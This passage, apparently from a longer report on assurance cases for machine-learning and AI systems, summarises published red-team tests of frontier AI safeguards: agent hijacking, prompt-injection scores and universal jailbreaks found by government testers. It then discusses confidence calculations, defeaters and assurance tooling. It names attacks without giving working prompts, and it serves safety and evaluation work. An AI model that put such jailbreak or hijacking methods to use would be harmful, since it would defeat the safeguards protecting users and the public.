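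A test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how the layers can fail together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the testers found two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. They first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. But when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, they could take control of the computers it was using in that session about 50% of the time. Separate tests of the software and the model could easily have missed this attack. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

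Later models are better at resisting known planted instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives its main model, Sol, a score of 0.91 on attacks through search results and software tools, up from 0.42 for GPT-5.1. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed about 61% of the time. The score covers only known attacks, but OpenAI has since added tests with GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent new ones.

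### Stress tests and the missing link to risk

Google DeepMind's strategy is closer to that of Clymer and colleagues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In an inability case, the developer uses capability tests to argue that the model could not give anyone enough help to cause severe harm. When that is no longer true, the developer needs a red-teamed case, in which they use stress tests to argue that the safeguards are sufficient.

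A stress test attacks the assumptions in the written argument. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the testers, so Shah and colleagues give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. If the team can't break the weakened version, the full system should be even harder to break. Shah and colleagues also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders may share the same blind spots.

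Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model is meant to supply that link. Its numbers are uncertain, but developers who use it must state how many attackers they expect and how long those attackers will persist, and a reviewer can dispute those figures.

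### What tests of real safeguards have found

Developers and government testers have published a good deal about red teaming since 2025. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards in three campaigns. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards separately, with access to prototypes, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers.

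UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check. These findings are directly relevant to the premise that the safeguards in the product match those in the test, since a classifier can't block material that bypasses it. OpenAI changed the settings, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained classifiers. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

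Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The government teams evaded early versions with planted instructions and disguised text. Anthropic patched several weaknesses individually, but it redesigned the safeguards after one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left related attacks open. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, which made their search much easier than it would be for an outsider. Neither company's account gives the number of testers or the hours each breach took, which a developer would need to plot an effort curve.

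UK AISI reports how long an expert took to break two systems released six months apart. The expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second. This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two systems and only biological misuse, and seven hours is a short time for a determined attacker. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the effort companies put into their defences seemed to matter more.

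For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used computation equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, though they also hinder some legitimate users. According to the security company Penligent, the system card reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered these attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The amount of computation spent searching for jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own.

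FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent comparison from the same month, looks more favourable. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. The cost of breaking a model varied by more than a factor of 100 across the four tested. The two findings on Sol are compatible because UK AISI tested it before launch and OpenAI then countered the attacks UK AISI reported. But $14,000 is less than half the novice's budget in the example safety case, so even this result would not be enough to support that case.

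Disputes over what counts as a breach make the evidence harder to interpret. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch in June 2026 and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. 0DIN, a company that pays people for finding jailbreaks, said it already had 11 on file. Readers can infer little about risk from such a count unless they also know what each jailbreak lets an attacker do.

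Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. The first factor resembles uplift. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects that flaw. Reviewers may raise the score these factors produce but not lower it.

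A developer could use such a scale to decide how fast to respond, with a level 4 jailbreak requiring action well before the month is over. The scale also makes public statements easier to interpret. For example, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical (level 4) jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1, which does not rule out jailbreaks at any lower level.

Several developers now also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI support this, but warn that sorting and managing the reports can take considerable work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. After fixing a reported jailbreak, developers can still use it to test later models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI repeated the attacks found in earlier testing periods to check that the new model resisted them, and also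 ran new automated searches for attacks.

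## Combining the evidence: confidence, doubts and software support

By now the developer of the stop-sign vehicle may have a proof about small pixel changes, a miss rate from ordinary traffic, a report of failed sticker attacks, signed data records and a log of false alarms. These results have no common unit, so the developer cannot add them up, and has to explain in the safety case what each one contributes and why together they are enough to support the top claim.

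### Results that answer different questions

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sorts evidence by which part of the chain of events leading to a failure it addresses. In this chain, training leaves a weakness in the model, some input exposes it, the model gives a wrong output, and the rest of the system fails to correct the error in time. The examples in this table come from the stop-sign vehicle.

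| Burton's category | Question it answers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | How often does the system fail on a representative sample? | No misses at 3,000 random signs | Rare failures that an attacker could search for |
| Weaknesses in the model | Which inputs make the model fail, and how do its errors cluster? | Sticker attacks, proofs and certificates | Whether a wrong output leads to a missed stop |
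| Measures in operation | What share of the model's errors does the system catch? | Tests of the lens check and the sign map | Errors that get past these measures |
| Measures in design | What did the developers do to prevent weaknesses? | Data records, adversarial training | Whether it worked |

Burton argues that no single category of evidence is normally enough, and that each can support the assumptions behind another. For example, a developer needs to know whether the detector's misses come in long runs before counting the tracker as a safeguard against them. Burton also points out that a system usually has more trouble noticing a missed object than rejecting a false detection. The design and testing of the model therefore have to do more to prevent missed signs.

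The scheme only partly fits attacks. Burton puts adversarial examples in the second category, but the final criterion is a failure rate that weights inputs by how often they occur, and an attacker can make a rare input common. Burton also relies on other standards to cover faults in the software and hardware that run the model. The developer has to add evidence about who could replace the model file or forge a camera frame.

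### How confidence adds up

Suppose the argument needs three claims to be true: the detector finds the sign early enough, the tracker keeps it until the car has stopped, and the camera monitor raises an alarm when the picture is unreliable. A reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all three are true is $0.95^3$, or about 86%. If they are not, the reviewer can add up the three 5% doubts. The chance that at least one claim is false is then at most 15%, so the confidence that all three are true is at least 85%.

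*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both calculations to a fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The fragment had seven necessary parts, and 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. For a case with 100 necessary parts at 99.3% each, multiplying the confidences gives about 50% for the whole, and adding the doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of only 30%.

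A false assumption shared by several claims can weaken an assurance case more than many small doubts. Suppose the threat model leaves out stickers, so testers use only clean signs to test the detector, tracker and monitor. One sticker can then make the claims about all three false. The detector misses the sign, the tracker has nothing to follow, and the monitor raises no alarm because the image is sharp.

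The 85% minimum applies only if the threat model is right, because the reviewer's three figures assumed it was. If the reviewer is 80% confident that nobody will use stickers, the minimum falls to $0.8 \times 0.85$, or 68%. Raising each of the three figures to 99% would lift it only to about 78%, so it would be better to test with stickers.

Stating the assumption as a separate claim in the case at least lets a reviewer question it. In a worked example in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), lower confidence in one assumption reduced confidence in the top claim. The paper's method records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, so a reader can tell whether low confidence comes from contrary evidence or a lack of evidence.

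More evidence raises confidence most when it could easily have turned out differently. Let $C$ be the claim that no permitted sticker defeats the detector, $E_1$ a first attack test that found none, and $E_2$ a second test that also found none. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

Suppose the first test left the reviewer 70% confident in the claim. Repeating it with the same settings would give the same result whether or not the claim is true, so the result has probability 1 either way and the confidence stays at 70%. Suppose a different team then tries printed stickers, and would have a 60% chance of finding one that works if the claim were false and no chance if it were true. The chance that this team finds none is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.82$. If it finds none, the reviewer's confidence rises to $0.7/0.82$, or about 85%.

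### Stating doubts and answering them

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and examining assurance cases. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses these cases in terms of logic, probability, deliberate challenge and the risks that remain. Barrett and colleagues apply the method in three stages.

The first stage is to build the positive case. Each step from subclaims to a claim must be logically valid, so if the subclaims do not quite imply the claim, the writers add a side claim that fills the gap. They then judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat each lowest-level claim as true. The second stage is to search for defeaters, the reasons for doubt that a case should record. In the third stage, someone assesses the unresolved doubts and decides whether to accept the risk. The aim is a case with no remaining credible doubt that could change the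 decision.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

Subclaim 1 is that the detector recognises a sign despite any permitted sticker. In the hypothetical report, two experts spent 20 days without finding a sticker that prevented this. The table shows how a developer might handle doubts about the link between the report and the subclaim.

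| Doubt | Type | How the developer investigates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly published sticker defeats this detector | Rebutting | Tests it on the model file in the car | Refuted: the sticker fails on all 300 test signs |
| The log describes an older model | Undermining | Compares the file's hash with the one in the report | Refuted: they match |
| The search was stuck, so finding nothing means little | Undercutting | Plants failures and reruns the attack | Refuted in part: the attack finds them, but real ones may be harder to find |
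| Printed stickers may behave differently from digital ones | Undercutting | Drives at printed stickers on a test track | Refuted for the distances and lighting tested |
| Somebody may invent a better attack next year | Undercutting | Cannot settle it now | Remains as a residual doubt |

Assurance 2.0 marks a claim as unsupported while a doubt about it is open, along with every claim above it, including the top one. The last doubt in the table would therefore block the case until someone with the authority to accept the risk does so. That person might require the developer to test new attacks within a week of their publication and to be able to switch off automated driving at junctions.

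Barrett and colleagues found no procedure in Assurance 2.0 for assessing a residual risk of this kind. A more basic difficulty is that developers often answer doubts about unknown attacks by promising to monitor for them, but then have to estimate the risk that the monitor misses an attack nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning that the system limits the harm even when it does not recognise the attack.

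It is also unclear how much refuting a doubt should increase confidence in a claim. On one view, it only restores the confidence the claim had before. On another, a claim that has survived a serious challenge deserves more confidence than one nobody has challenged. Some engineers count refuted doubts, so that "18 out of 20" describes a case with two still open, but adding trivial doubts that are easy to refute can inflate this count. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact, especially when the developer dismisses it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

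### The dispute over numbers

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods for assessing confidence, and one had a positive opinion. Only two had applied such a method to a real system. All 19 relied on review, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

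The interviewees doubted that anyone could reliably turn a page of engineering judgement into a number, or defend "86%" to a regulator. Some thought an unfounded number was worse than none, because managers who trust numbers elsewhere would trust this one too. The one interviewee who supported using numbers had found that experts gave useful answers when asked to correct a starting estimate instead of inventing a figure.

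According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples in papers on numerical methods and either had little success or got implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to justify fielding a critical system. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, add that the methods' output depends on subjective input values.

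Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method applies probabilities only to cases that reviewers have already judged sound, and that its calculations are cautious. They attach little meaning to the absolute result and use it to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help most. In the calculation with the shared threat model, for instance, the figure of 68% matters less than the finding that sticker tests would help more than better tracker tests. The latest version of their method, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), treats subclaims differently according to how independent and diverse they are.

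Barrett and colleagues tried to make the input values depend less on one person by having several language models act as a panel of experts. The procedure is repeatable, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time, particularly if its models were trained on much the same text.

A developer can avoid part of the dispute by putting the probability inside the claim. For example, 300 random tests can support the claim that "the same attack would succeed on fewer than 1% of similar signs". Whether the test signs were similar remains a matter of judgement, and the developer can present it as one in the case.

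### Software for building and checking cases

The basic tool is an editor for drawing the argument and linking each claim to its evidence. Engineers write Assurance 2.0 cases in Adelard's editor, ASCE. NASA's AdvoCATE uses Goal Structuring Notation and can generate parts of an argument from patterns.

An assurance-case editor can find a claim with no evidence beneath it, but it cannot check whether evidence is relevant. CLARISSA, a DARPA-funded project presented by Varadarajan, Rushby and colleagues (2024), also analyses the content of a case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how it applies a logic solver to a case written in ASCE, which can reveal problems such as contradictory claims. The solver can only use the claims and rules that people give it, so it would not detect that the threat model leaves out stickers unless somebody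 had written a rule requiring them.

Other software keeps the evidence up to date as the system changes. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao) proposes the Composable Assurance Framework, which turns each result into a machine-readable record with six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. One example records an image classifier's 85% accuracy under AutoAttack. The evidence field contains a hash of the model file, so software can detect when a result belongs to an older version. When a component changes, the framework reruns only the checks that depend on it, and it blocks a release that breaks a stated policy.

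Zhao demonstrates this on a hypothetical chatbot that looks up answers in a document collection. The collection has 8,000 documents with 95% factual accuracy, and the developer adds 2,000 with 80% accuracy. The framework computes a weighted average of 92% for the combined collection. After release, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, which automatically triggers both an alert, set at 3%, and a return to the previous version, set at 4%.

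The rules for combining evidence are the weak point under attack. If accuracy is averaged over 10,000 documents, ten with planted instructions would lower it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Zhao suggests combining two models by taking the lower robustness value, so models with 80% and 60% would together get 60%. But if no attacked picture fools both models, both are right on only 40%, and a system that needs them to agree is less robust than the rule predicts. Someone therefore has to justify each rule before the software applies it automatically. Zhao accepts that some properties are hard to measure and suggests adding signed expert reviews that the software cannot override.

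Template libraries have also grown. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify claims, arguments and evidence and provide four reusable patterns for problems such as systems that keep changing or that have no agreed right answers to test against. They apply the approach to a government system that evaluates tenders. They also propose three linked tools: a builder for developers, a validator for regulators or independent assessors, and a shared registry of approved cases. Like AMLAS, such a library saves work on the structure, but the developer still has to identify the threats.

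Researchers now use language models to draft assurance cases and look for doubts about them. *CoDefeater* (2024) tests the search for doubts on two case studies, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) extends the idea to reviewing whole cases. A model can easily generate a long list of plausible doubts, so a useful evaluation has to measure how many are real and how many serious ones the model missed. A developer could measure both by hiding known flaws in an old case, such as a log for the wrong model file, and giving the case to the model. Using the same model to write and review a case would be risky, because it may overlook the same things both times.

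### How companies manage security evidence

Few companies seem ready for this kind of automation. For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people at six European companies that make or supply vehicles, medical systems and the tools for them. Four of the companies were still working out their security processes and templates. Practice also varied between teams in the same company, and interviewees at three companies said their organisations had no set structure for storing security evidence. The wider situation may be worse, because many other companies declined to take part, saying that nobody there was working on the subject yet.

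Two companies kept their evidence in one central tool, and four left it with individual projects or teams. Central storage makes evidence easier to find and reuse, but it also gives an intruder a single place to look. From a report on failed sticker attacks, for example, an attacker could learn which ideas to skip and which came close to working. Scattered storage limits what an intruder can find, but it makes it hard to assemble the evidence for a function that involves several departments, such as stopping at a sign. Some interviewees favoured a tool that holds only links to the evidence, with each team controlling access to its own files.

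One interviewee noted that a vehicle may be on the road for 15 to 20 years, so the developer needs suppliers to keep providing information long after the sale. The interviewees wanted software that identifies which requirements and tests matter for security, and which evidence a change affects. Knowing which evidence is affected would help a developer apply a list of events that reopen a claim.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

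People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons to believe it. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed dangers they would have found with more care. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

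This habit is more dangerous when there is an attacker, because years without an accident are little evidence of safety against a new threat. The interviews by Diemert and colleagues also partly support the criticism. Twelve of the 19 interviewees had prepared cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract, and only six said they had used a confidence assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system.

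Greenblatt argues that safety cases for advanced AI harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They call a case that merely approves decisions already made "paper safety", and think this is especially likely when the case is written after development. They recommend starting the case when development begins and letting it change the design. If the developer of the stop-sign vehicle had written down early on that the detector depends on sign stickers being rare, engineers could still have added a map of known signs.

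Adversarial review addresses the bias more directly. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not work on the case, and by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the two sides' biases partly cancel out. The comparison holds only if the challengers have similar resources. An outside reviewer with two weeks and no access to the model is poorly placed to challenge a team that spent two years on the case.

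The evidence that challenge works is mostly anecdotal. One of Diemert's interviewees worked for a company that had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first searched for doubts systematically, it found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, roughly 12 of them hard to fix. Barrett and colleagues cite another example, in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it was vulnerable to accidental launch. Neither account has a comparison group, so neither shows how much an ordinary review with the same effort would have found. Interviewees also complained that a search for doubts has no natural end.

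Publishing the case allows people the developer did not choose to review it. Feakins and colleagues could point out the missing argument in an outline for advanced AI only because the outline was public. Security limits how much a developer can publish, because a full case would include the unsuccessful attacks, the residual doubts and perhaps the exact threshold of the camera monitor. The developer could publish the claims, the threat model and the amount of testing, and show the details to independent reviewers bound by confidentiality. Any reader could then see if the threat model left out stickers.
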